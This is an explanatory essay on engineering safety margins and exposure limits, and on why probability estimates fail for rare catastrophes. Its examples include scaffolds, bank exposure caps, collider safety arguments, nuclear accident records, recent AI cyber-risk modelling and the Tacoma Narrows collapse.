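# Safety margins and exposure limits against catastrophes that models cannot predict

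## What are safety margins and exposure limits?

A safety margin is the difference between what people expect a system to bear and what would make it fail. An exposure limit caps how much a person, firm or society can lose, whatever the cause or likelihood of the loss. Both are called buffers. Engineers, toxicologists and bank regulators use buffers against accidents they have not predicted, and sometimes against accidents their own calculations rule out.

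*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006), an essay on the ethics of engineering, explains the reasoning with an imaginary ship. A shipbuilder presents a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. Analysts carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, in which they model the chains of events that could lead to harm and estimate its likelihood and size. They find that the probability of sinking is tiny and that lifeboats would cost, on average, more than a billion dollars for each life saved. The same money could save many more people elsewhere, so on these figures the ship should sail without lifeboats.

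Hansson thinks that a good engineer should keep the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result may be a disaster. Some invented figures show how much the cost per life saved depends on the probability of sinking. Suppose the lifeboats cost $10 million over the life of the ship and would save 2,000 people if it sank. If the chance of sinking is one in 200,000, they cost $1 billion per life saved. If the analysts missed a flaw and the true chance is one in 200, they cost $1 million per life saved.

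The Titanic is a real counterpart to the story. Its hull had a double bottom and sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed the ship was unsinkable, and its owners gave it lifeboats for only about half of those on board. It sank in April 1912, and about 1,500 people died.

### Load, capacity and margin

Load is whatever a system has to bear: the weight on a floor, the water behind a dam, the losses that a bank takes in a bad year. Capacity is the most that the system can bear before it fails. Engineers state the reserve between the two in either of two ways:

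- safety margin = capacity − largest expected load
- safety factor = capacity ÷ largest expected load

Scaffolding is an everyday example of a safety margin. Under *Supported Scaffolds » Frame or Fabricated*, guidance from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, a scaffold must hold its own weight plus at least four times the maximum intended load. A scaffold intended to carry up to 500 kg of workers and bricks must therefore hold at least 2,000 kg in addition to its own weight. At that minimum, the safety factor is 4 and the margin is 1,500 kg.

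Other fields use very different ratios. For airliners, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets a general factor of only 1.5 on the limit load, the largest load that designers expect in service. Extra strength usually adds weight that the aircraft has to lift. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), food toxicologists traditionally set the highest permitted human dose of a substance at one hundredth of the highest dose, per kilogram of body weight, that caused no observable harm to laboratory animals.

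Some reserves are easier to express as an amount than as a ratio, such as the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. Hansson uses the word "margin" only for these additive reserves. The difference matters when loads change, because a safety factor of 4 gives a reserve that grows with the load, whereas a fixed reserve of 1,500 kg on a scaffold becomes less adequate as the load increases.

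People have presumably always built things somewhat stronger than they had to, but expressing that extra strength as a number is more recent. Hansson traces the term "safety factor" to an 1858 manual by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. This extra strength allows for heavy loads, weak materials, and mistakes in the engineers' own theory.

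### Capping the loss

A tourist who leaves most of her cash in the hotel safe has set an exposure limit. Pickpockets are just as likely to steal from her, but they can take only what is in her purse.

Explosives plants also use exposure limits. The US Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1212-2025* (2025), a safety standard for work with explosives, allows at each workplace only the minimum quantity of explosives and number of people needed to do the job safely and efficiently. Staff must remove any excess explosives and, where practical, divide the rest into separated portions so that if one detonates, it does not set off the others. Every room that contains explosives must display the maximum amount of explosives and number of people allowed in it at any one time.

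The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Large exposures*, part of the international rules for banks, caps the money a bank can have at stake with any single borrower or other counterparty at 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is its core reserve for absorbing losses. A bank with $10 billion of such capital can therefore have at most $2.5 billion at stake with one company. If the company collapses overnight and pays back nothing, the bank loses at most a quarter of its reserve and survives. The cap is the same however likely the company seems to fail. Counterparties that would very likely fail together count as one, and the main exemption is for governments.

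A safety margin makes failure less likely, while an exposure limit reduces the harm if failure happens. A stronger scaffold is less likely to fall, but a fall would hurt the people on it just as badly. A scaffold that holds four times its intended load may still collapse completely at five times. Halving the explosive allowed in a room does not stop a worker from dropping a tool, but it caps the loss if the tool sets something off, as long as somebody enforces the limit.

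Many systems need both a safety margin and an exposure limit, and one may depend on the other. When designers plan a blast-resistant wall under the Department of Energy's standard, they start from the maximum permitted quantity of explosive, which is the exposure limit. They convert it into an equivalent weight of TNT and add 20% as a safety margin. If workers bring in twice the permitted quantity, the excess is five times the margin.

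Hansson's lifeboats are closer to a limit than to a margin, because they reduce deaths after a ship sinks rather than keep it afloat. Hansson classes them as a safety barrier, one of a chain of defences that are each meant to work if the one before fails. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Margins are safety reserves. A cap on explosives fits best under inherently safe design, because it removes part of the hazard instead of guarding against it.

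### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists distinguish two situations in which people must act without knowing what will happen. Under risk, they know the probability of each outcome. Under uncertainty, they do not know the probabilities, or know them too roughly to rely on, or cannot even list the possible outcomes. (The everyday sense of "risk" is looser, and many engineers use the word for probability multiplied by severity.)

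In *From the casino to the jungle*, Hansson (2009) contrasts the risk a gambler faces at a roulette table with the uncertainty an explorer faces when deciding whether to enter a jungle that may hold unknown dangers. Roulette is about as close to pure risk as real life gets. Hansson holds that life is usually more like the jungle, and calls the habit of reasoning as if it were the casino the "tuxedo fallacy".

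Many decisions fall between risk and uncertainty. A manufacturer with long records of how often a component breaks can reasonably treat the failure rate as known. An expert's guess about a new type of component deserves less trust, even if it is stated just as precisely. Human behaviour is even harder to predict. Some drivers, given cars with better brakes, have driven faster or braked later, and it is difficult to see how a designer could have quantified that beforehand. Treating a decision as one under risk is often useful, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it is a simplification, because almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty.

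A probability does not show how much evidence supports it. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a report on surprises in the petroleum industry, illustrates this with two coins. Someone about to toss an ordinary coin puts the chance of heads at 50%, based on symmetry and long experience. Someone about to toss a coin that they have not been allowed to see, and that may not be normal, will probably also say 50%, but with almost nothing to base it on.

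### Three failures of prediction

Sometimes forecasters know that an event can happen but badly misjudge its probability. In *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models*, the economist Kay (2015) uses the Swiss franc as an example. Switzerland pegged the franc to the euro from 2011 until January 2015, and traders who bet against the franc during that time made small, regular profits. Kay compares them to motorists who tailgate. A crash is unlikely on any one day but very likely over enough days. (An event with a one-in-1,000 chance each day has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 days.) Some banks nevertheless estimated the danger from the franc's past daily movements, and a few even used data from when the peg was in place. Kay calls this type of event a "predictable improbability".

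In other cases the model is wrong, and every probability it produces is suspect. In 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of the bank Goldman Sachs, reported "25 standard deviation events, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how far results usually fall from their average, and claims like Viniar's usually assume that results follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Under that assumption, events this extreme would not occur even once in the lifetime of the universe. Kay argues that they were "off-model", meaning that they came from something the modellers had left out. He believes that most observed extremes arise this way and few from extraordinary bad luck, but he gives no count of cases.

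Gas explosions are an example from outside finance. According to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, every hydrocarbon gas can explode in the open air once the cloud passes a critical size, but until about 1960 specialists believed that natural gas could not. Their experiments had used too little gas, and later trials with larger volumes showed that it could. An analyst in 1955 could have had perfect statistics on gas leaks and still given an open-air explosion a probability of zero.

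Then there are events that nobody has imagined. Kay points out that nobody could have assigned a probability to the invention of the wheel beforehand, because conceiving of the wheel would have meant inventing it. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous in 2002, but engineers already distinguished known unknowns from unknown unknowns in the 1950s (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016). People also often call such events "black swans", a term from the writer Nassim Taleb.

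Researchers disagree about what counts as a black swan. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, applies the term to any extreme event that surprises people given what they know and believe. This includes events unknown to everyone, events known to others but not to the analysts, and events the analysts considered but dismissed as negligible. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, would reserve the term for unknown unknowns because the wider usage can mislead and encourage poor risk management. An advantage of Aven's usage is that it makes clear that whether an event is a surprise depends on the observer. For example, Kay thinks any perceptive observer could have foreseen the end of the franc's peg, yet Goldman Sachs described it as a "20-plus standard deviation" occurrence, which means that it lay outside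 the bank's model.

Real accidents can also fall into more than one category. A blowout, the uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well, is one of the first risks a drilling company analyses. In the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the crew misjudged the results of a pressure test and failed to notice fluid entering the well, although the logs showed it. The flow then overwhelmed the equipment for diverting gas, and the valve meant to cut the pipe and seal the well failed to seal it. Blowouts were familiar, but probably nobody had thought this combination of failures relevant beforehand.

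None of this applies to bad luck within a sound model. Experts can calculate quite precisely how often extreme waves occur, and companies build offshore platforms to withstand very large ones. An even larger wave may destroy a platform even if the calculations were correct.

### Estimating and buffering together

People set a buffer in case their estimate of an event's probability is wrong. Probability estimates let a shipping company compare lifeboats with fire doors and spend its money where it expects to save the most lives. A buffer doesn't provide such a ranking, but it can still protect passengers if the ranking was based on a mistake.

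Buffers still require some estimates. A scaffold builder who applies a factor of 4 must first decide what the maximum intended load is, and if that figure is too low, four times it may not be enough. The Department of Energy's safety distances between buildings depend on the "maximum credible event", the largest amount of explosive that could credibly go off in one accident, so somebody has to judge what is credible. The builder and the safety officer can skip the harder estimate of how often, and by what route, things will go beyond what they expect.

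Most decisions combine safety factors with probabilistic assessment. Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that the two methods complement each other. Probabilistic assessment is good for setting priorities and judging how effective a safety measure is, but most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure. Safety factors are essential against dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

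Banking rules have the same structure. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires banks to hold capital in proportion to the estimated riskiness of their assets. The minimum requirement is implicitly based on the assumption that a bank has spread its lending over infinitely many tiny loans. A loan to one huge borrower violates that assumption, so the committee describes its 25% cap on exposure to a single borrower as a "backstop" to the capital rules.

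The explosives standard combines the methods even more closely. Managers must document a hazard analysis before any operation begins, and may use fault trees or event trees, which are standard tools of probabilistic assessment. For most work with certain very insensitive explosives, the standard treats accidental detonation as not credible and requires only protection against fire. The maximum quantities of explosive and numbers of people must still be posted in the rooms.

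## Why do probability estimates fail for rare catastrophes?

Suppose experts put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader should not simply adopt that figure, because the experts may have made a mistake. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. The overall probability also depends on how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case.

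A standard rule of probability combines these quantities:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(X | A) is the experts' one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe still has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The two terms are then:

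- sound argument: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion
- flawed argument: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the experts are wrong. The same reasoning applies when experts call an event impossible, as some once did with open-air explosions of natural gas. They had set P(X | A) to zero, which does not reduce the second term.

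Retractions give a rough idea of how often scientific arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that found a raw retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The true rate of serious errors is probably higher because journals do not retract every flawed paper, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

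P(X | not A) is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If the catastrophe had a one in a million chance under a flawed argument, instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only about two in a billion. The real risk may therefore not be one in a million, but nobody can rely on the figure of one in a billion without some reason to think that the catastrophe would be very unlikely even if the experts were wrong.

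The correction matters only when the reported probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Adding one in a million to an estimate of 10% changes almost nothing, and few people would worry about an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire. But an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand deaths on average.

### Does more uncertainty mean more risk?

Ord and colleagues argue that doubts about the reasoning behind an extremely low probability estimate should raise it, because the true probability could be much higher but only slightly lower. They accept that, in general, such doubts make a probability less certain but not necessarily higher, since experts may have overestimated the danger. When experts call an event almost certain, allowing for mistakes lowers the probability.

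Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that even dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, which makes *not* dropping it just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply is sensible, but it limits what the formula can do, because somebody must first judge which activities could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and people can make that judgement only about dangers they have thought of.

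The formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. Even if there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that readers should take expert estimates at face value, the weighted average of the two views is about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate.

### Theory, model and calculation

An argument about risk can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start from a theory of gravity. They then build a model by choosing which bodies to include and measuring their positions, speeds and masses. Finally, they do the calculations. The argument is sound only if all three parts are good enough for the purpose, so

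P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

Ord and colleagues give historical examples of each kind of failure. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory failed because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. The yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

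Simple mistakes are common even when lives are at stake. About 1–2% of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dosing error. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful than hospital staff, and suggest that each simple calculation has a one in a thousand chance of containing a mistake.

Analysts often allow for uncertainty by giving each input a range or its most pessimistic value. This helps if they have measured something badly. It would not have helped the designers of Castle Bravo, because the reaction they missed was not one of their inputs.

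### The Large Hadron Collider

In 1999, physicists had to show that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, near New York, would not destroy the Earth by producing strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole planet into more strangelets. They pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, yet the stars survive. They calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

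Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk they had calculated. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the argument had overlooked a reason the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, which is that nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years with a flawed safety argument.

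The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, raised fears that it would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the legal scholar Johnson (2017), describes how the case for its safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. A CERN report in 2003 relied on Hawking radiation, a predicted effect that would make small black holes evaporate but that no experiment had confirmed. A pioneer of the theory questioned it the next year, and CERN commissioned new work.

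A 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments that small black holes made in a collider would not destroy the Earth. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay rapidly. If they did not, they would pose a special danger in a collider only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, which is unlikely under current physics. If both arguments failed, the black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

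Ord and colleagues praised this work but did not think it settled the question. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument for a figure that low.

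The collider has since run without causing a catastrophe. This does not settle the dispute, because a machine with a one in a million chance of disaster would almost certainly have run safely too. Johnson also argues that disinterested reviewers were scarce. All five members of CERN's safety group came from its own Theory Division, and about half of the world's particle physicists go to CERN for their research. He adds that none of this means the collider is dangerous.

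### Extrapolating from past events

Physicists had to rely on theory to estimate the risk of a collider destroying the planet, because it has never happened. Other hazards, such as terrorism and market crashes, have long records, but most of the recorded events are small. To estimate the probability of a very large one, analysts have to choose a formula for how quickly probability falls as size increases, then extend it beyond most or all of their data.

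Several formulas often fit the same data equally well. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard applied three of them to the death tolls of terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. One was a power law, in which probability falls relatively slowly as the death toll rises. It gave a chance of about 30% that at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 would happen in those 40 years. Mohler (2013) points out in a *Discussion* of the paper that its forecasts of the probability of another attack on that scale between 2012 and 2021 ranged from 4% to 94%, depending on the formula and the assumed frequency of attacks.

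All three formulas had passed the usual statistical tests. In their *Rejoinder*, Clauset and Woodard (2014) give some priority to the power law because it is the only one with a published explanation of how large attacks arise. That may well be a good reason, but it comes from theory rather than from the death tolls, which brings back the possibility that the theory is wrong.

Even if the power law is right, analysts still have to estimate its tail exponent, which determines how fast probability falls as events get larger. With an exponent of 3, an event ten times as large is 1,000 times rarer, but with an exponent of 2 it is only 100 times rarer. A lower exponent means a fatter tail, with more of the total harm coming from a few extreme events.

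Records can also mislead because they come from survivors. A bank that loses everything disappears from the list of banks, so investors who study the remaining ones see a safer history than the industry had. Tegmark and Bostrom make the same point about the Earth. Its long survival doesn't show that planet-destroying catastrophes are rare, because nobody would be here to study the record if one had happened.

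### One day in 46 years

*Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) measured how much the statistics of financial markets depend on single events. Taleb used daily prices for about 40 economic variables, including stock indices, currencies, metals and crops, over periods of 16 to 56 years. For each variable, he calculated the kurtosis, a common measure of how extreme the outliers are. Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each price movement, so a movement ten times as large counts 10,000 times as much.

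He then asked how much of the total came from the single largest day. If prices followed the normal distribution, that day would account for about 0.6% of the total over 10,000 days. It accounted for 79% over 56 years for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and 94% over 46 years for silver. An analyst who started collecting silver data the day after its largest daily move would have got a very different result.

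A calm record is only limited evidence of safety. In the same data, the Swiss franc's largest daily move accounted for only 5% of its kurtosis over 38 years, but the data end well before the franc's extreme move in January 2015, when its peg to the euro ended.

Taleb also estimated the tail exponent more than 40,000 times, using different samples of economic data. The average error was greater than 1, the difference between an exponent of 2 and one of 3. A smaller change multiplied the expected shortfall (the expected loss beyond a chosen threshold) by more than ten. A bank that used such an estimate to set its reserves could be wrong by a similar factor.

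Extreme movements in Taleb's data had no typical size. Under a normal distribution, movements that exceed a high threshold usually exceed it only slightly. In his data, upward movements of more than 10 times the average daily movement averaged about 14 times, and those of more than 20 times averaged about 36 times, although the second average comes from only six movements. A bank that prepares for a crisis of a particular size may therefore foresee the crisis and still fail. Taleb says this happened to Morgan Stanley, which predicted a credit crisis but not how bad it would be.

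These results concern markets, and kurtosis is especially unstable because it raises deviations to the fourth power. Taleb found that ordinary variation was much more predictable. A year's average movement was a reasonable guide to the next year's. He advises using models for ordinary events and, where extremes dominate, changing how much one stands to lose.

### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is a good test of probabilistic risk assessment because the industry has developed the method further than almost any other industry has. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared the method's predictions with the record up to 2011, when the world's reactors had run for a total of 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years.

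| | Highest typical prediction, per reactor-year | Expected by 2011 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 | 3 to 5 |
| Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.1 | 2 to 4 |

The observed numbers are ranges because the three reactor failures at Fukushima can count as one event or three. The other accidents were Three Mile Island, which released little radioactivity, and Chernobyl.

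Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few events, and simple arithmetic supports them. If the predictions were correct, the chance of three or more core damage events would still be roughly 10–20%. The chance of two or more large releases would be only 1% or less, but that count includes Chernobyl, and the predictions were for light-water reactors, a different type. Excluding Chernobyl and counting Fukushima once leaves one large release, which had a chance of roughly 10%.

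To get more data, Sornette and colleagues used a database of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents, most of them much smaller. Events costing more than $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as implied by the loss curve in an American safety study from the 1970s. The losses followed a power law with a very fat tail (an exponent of about 0.7). The rate of incidents fell after Chernobyl, but the proportion that became very costly did not change significantly.

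They suggest that the assessments underestimated how accidents escalate. In their simple model, an accident continues to a further stage with probability *p*, and each stage adds *m* times as much damage as the one before. If *m* is greater than 1, the losses have a power-law tail:

tail exponent = −ln *p* ÷ ln *m*

The safety study's curve corresponds to *p* = 0.90 and *m* = 1.05, which gives an exponent of about 2.2. The actual losses correspond to *p* = 0.95 and *m* = 1.10, which gives about 0.5, close to the directly measured 0.7. In the far tail, a loss ten times as large is about 145 times rarer with the first pair of values but only 3 or 4 times rarer with the second. Each input differs by only about 5% between the two pairs, and an analyst could easily make an error of that size without noticing.

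The comparison has weaknesses. Its database came partly from newspaper reports and mixed different kinds of facilities, and Sornette and colleagues do not consider it reliable enough to guide policy. Specialists also already accepted that the old curve might underestimate extreme events. But even a power law may be too optimistic. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) presents evidence that the largest nuclear accidents are outliers even from a fat-tailed distribution, perhaps because accidents run out of control once they pass a certain size.

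### When estimates deserve trust

Some tiny probabilities are reliable. Lottery operators know the chance of winning the jackpot because they designed the process and can check it against millions of tickets every week. Estimates of rare disasters also deserve more trust when the same model has correctly predicted smaller, more frequent accidents. Probabilistic risk assessment is useful even if its overall probability estimates are wrong. Sornette and colleagues credit it with helping nuclear engineers find weaknesses and build better safety barriers.

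Independent arguments can make a low estimate much more credible. In the example of the one in a billion catastrophe, suppose a second team reaches the same conclusion by a completely different method, and its argument also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. If the catastrophe would still have a one in a thousand chance when both are flawed, the possibility of flaws adds one in a billion to the estimate instead of one in a million.

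This works only if the arguments are independent. Two teams that rely on the same theory can be wrong for the same reason, and colleagues may share assumptions. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red team" argue that the danger is real against a "blue team" that tries to assess it objectively. They think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

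### Putting numbers on AI risks

Researchers have recently begun to estimate the risks of advanced AI in the same way. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable has probabilities that depend on the variables leading into it. When there is new evidence about one variable, a computer updates the probabilities of the others.

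The paper's example is a network of variables for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The variables include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well AI can tailor them to each victim, and how well defences work. In one experiment, people clicked on 54% of fully automated, personalised messages, about the same as for messages written by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. Where data are scarce, expert opinion can fill the gap, with more weight given to experts who are more confident. Analysts have used similar networks for ship collisions and for chain reactions of accidents in chemical plants, where data are also limited. The phishing network only illustrates the method, and the paper does not propose a definitive threshold.

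*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of cyberattack and estimates the yearly damage of each using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected damage.

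Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of the models, a ransomware attack on smaller companies. For the others, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate experts. On the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the risk were higher than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when one person calls a risk "high" and another calls it "moderate".

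A probability estimate can also depend on how analysts define the event, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains. If one chatbot conversation in ten million leads to serious harm, each conversation is very safe, but a billion conversations a year will lead to about 100 cases. The paper suggests that analysts can be cautious by using the upper end of a probability's range, which protects against uncertain inputs but not against a cause they have left out. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes to re-estimate an AI system's risk continually from its observed behaviour and to set a "risk budget" for each component. This budget resembles an exposure limit but caps estimated harm, so it works only if the estimate is right.

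*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. The usual way to test a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but the AI catastrophes that most concern these researchers have not happened. The participants saw more promise in building several models on different assumptions. If the models produce similar results, those results deserve more confidence. Even if their estimates of a risk differ, the same safeguard may reduce it most in every model. As with the collider, similar results are weaker evidence if the models rely on the same experts or test results.

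The workshop also concluded that many current methods may produce only lower bounds on risk, because analysts can model just a fraction of the ways AI could cause harm. A lower bound can justify action if the modelled scenarios alone are too dangerous, since adding the missing ones would not lower the estimate. But showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound, which would have to cover the scenarios that nobody has modelled.

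## How does a safety margin protect against causes nobody foresaw?

A safety margin can protect against causes that nobody has modelled because many different causes lead to the same kind of failure. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give the example of a motorist who stays at least three seconds behind the car in front. That car may brake suddenly because of a deer, a burst tyre or something the motorist has never heard of. She will hit it only if the gap closes before she can stop, so the three seconds help whatever the cause.

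A steel beam can fail in only a few ways, called failure modes. It can bend permanently, snap, buckle, or crack after repeated loading. These failures have many more possible causes. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder (2014) lists 32 foreseeable hazards to structures, from snow and traffic to avalanches, vandalism and miscommunication, and doubts that such a list could ever be complete. But nearly all of these hazards either increase the load on a structure or weaken it, and spare strength helps against both.

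Suppose engineers expect a bridge to carry at most 100 units of load and build it to bear 200. If the load then rises by 30% and the bridge loses 20% of its strength, the load is 130 and the strength 160, so the bridge stands. The engineers did not have to know what would cause either change. The extra load might come from heavier lorries, ice or a mistake in the original estimate, and the lost strength might come from rust, poor steel or a chemical reaction that nobody has discovered yet.

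All these causes use up the same reserve. In the example, the reserve shrinks from 100 units to 30, so the bridge has less protection against the next surprise. If the load rose by 50% and the strength fell by 30%, the bridge would have to carry 150 units with a strength of 140 and would collapse, although it could have survived either change alone.

Engineers can also plan for damage without knowing what will cause it. Research on progressive collapse, in which local damage spreads until a whole building falls, increased after the 1995 bombing of a federal office building in Oklahoma City. In Building Design+Construction's *Progressive collapse*, the structural engineer Peter DiMaggio says that designers usually cannot know exactly what will damage a building, so he recommends a structure that would stay up without one of its main columns. The designer removes a column from the calculation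 and checks that the others can carry its load. The result is the same whether a bomb, a gas explosion or a lorry destroys the column.

The magazine also reports that one of the World Trade Center towers at first stayed up after an airliner destroyed two-thirds of the columns on the side it hit. The impact had used up much of the tower's reserve strength, and the tower collapsed after fires weakened the remaining steel.

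### Five sources of failure

Hansson reports that, on standard accounts of structural engineering, safety factors compensate for five sources of failure:

1. higher loads than expected
2. worse materials than expected
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
4. failure mechanisms that may be unknown
5. human error, for example in the design

Engineers can often assign probabilities to variations in loads and materials, because they can record loads and test materials, but they rarely have enough data on the extremes. Suppose samples of a material have an average strength of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Two standard formulas for such data, the gamma and lognormal distributions, both imply that 15–16% of samples are weaker than 80. But the lognormal implies that only about 3 in a million are weaker than 40, while the gamma implies about 47 in a million. A laboratory that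 tests a few hundred samples cannot tell which is right. Hansson considers this lack of data a major reason engineers use safety factors even for loads and materials, which they would in theory prefer to treat with probabilities.

The other three sources involve mistakes in the engineers' theory or in how they apply it. Hansson doubts that a calculation can be accurately adjusted for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Ord and colleagues give a formula meant to make this correction, but using it requires a guess about how likely a disaster would be if the original argument were flawed.

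Human error is especially hard to include in reliability analysis. In 2014 Vrouwenvelder wrote that a meaningful connection between structural reliability analysis and the study of human error was still far away. Engineers dealt with mistakes mainly through separate quality assurance procedures. A safety factor covers mistakes if they are small enough. A bridge with a factor of 2 can survive if its designer underestimates the load by a third, but not if a misplaced decimal point makes the estimate ten times too low.

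### Partial safety factors

A single safety factor combines the allowance for heavy loads with the allowance for weak materials. Many building codes separate them. The designer multiplies the load by one "partial" safety factor, divides the resistance (the strength) by another, and checks that the structure still holds:

load × load factor ≤ resistance ÷ resistance factor

With a load factor of 1.3 and a resistance factor of 1.25, the bridge in the example passes because its reduced strength, 200 ÷ 1.25 = 160, exceeds its increased load, 100 × 1.3 = 130. Dividing by 1.25 removes 20%, so to pass, a bridge must be able to carry 30% more load with 20% less strength, which is exactly the combination of surprises that this bridge later meets. The weakest bridge that would pass has a strength of 130 × 1.25 = 162.5.

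Designers usually apply these factors to figures that are already cautious. Clausen and Cantwell give the example of a load that only 5% of loads exceed and a strength that 95% of samples reach. The factors can include separate allowances for errors in measurement, for errors in the model and for how many people will be in or near the structure. (How engineers choose the size of the factors is a question for later.)

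Real structures have many loads and many kinds of resistance. Engineers therefore use a more general version of the rule, with a function *g* that is zero or more as long as the structure is safe:

g(load × load factor, resistance ÷ resistance factor) ≥ 0

In the simplest case, *g* is resistance minus load. Each failure mode needs its own *g*, because the load that snaps a beam is different from the load that buckles it. The partial factors allow for errors in the numbers that go into *g*. If nobody has written a *g* for a failure mode, the factors can't be applied to it.

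Thorburn and MacArthur, writing about the European building codes, argue that too much emphasis on partial safety factors hides the real risk of failure. In their view, adjusting the factors affects cost and everyday performance, but gross errors in design or construction pose the greatest danger to the public.

### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a large margin against the push of the wind, but a moderate wind destroyed it four months after it opened. According to *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapses* (Rogers, 2023), its designers had allowed for the push of a 120-mile-per-hour wind, and the bridge had already survived a storm with 50-mile-per-hour winds. On 7 November 1940 it collapsed in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so the steady push that morning was about an eighth of what the designers had allowed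 for.

The deck had moved up and down in the wind since it was built. That morning a clamp on one of the main cables slipped and the deck began to twist, eventually tilting 45 degrees in each direction. The tilt changed how air flowed above and below the deck, which made the deck tilt further. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by the Washington State Department of Transportation, calls this motion "self-excited" because the twisting produced the forces that made it grow. Engineers call it torsional flutter, though they still disagree about some details of the collapse. Stronger steel might only have delayed the collapse, since the twisting kept growing.

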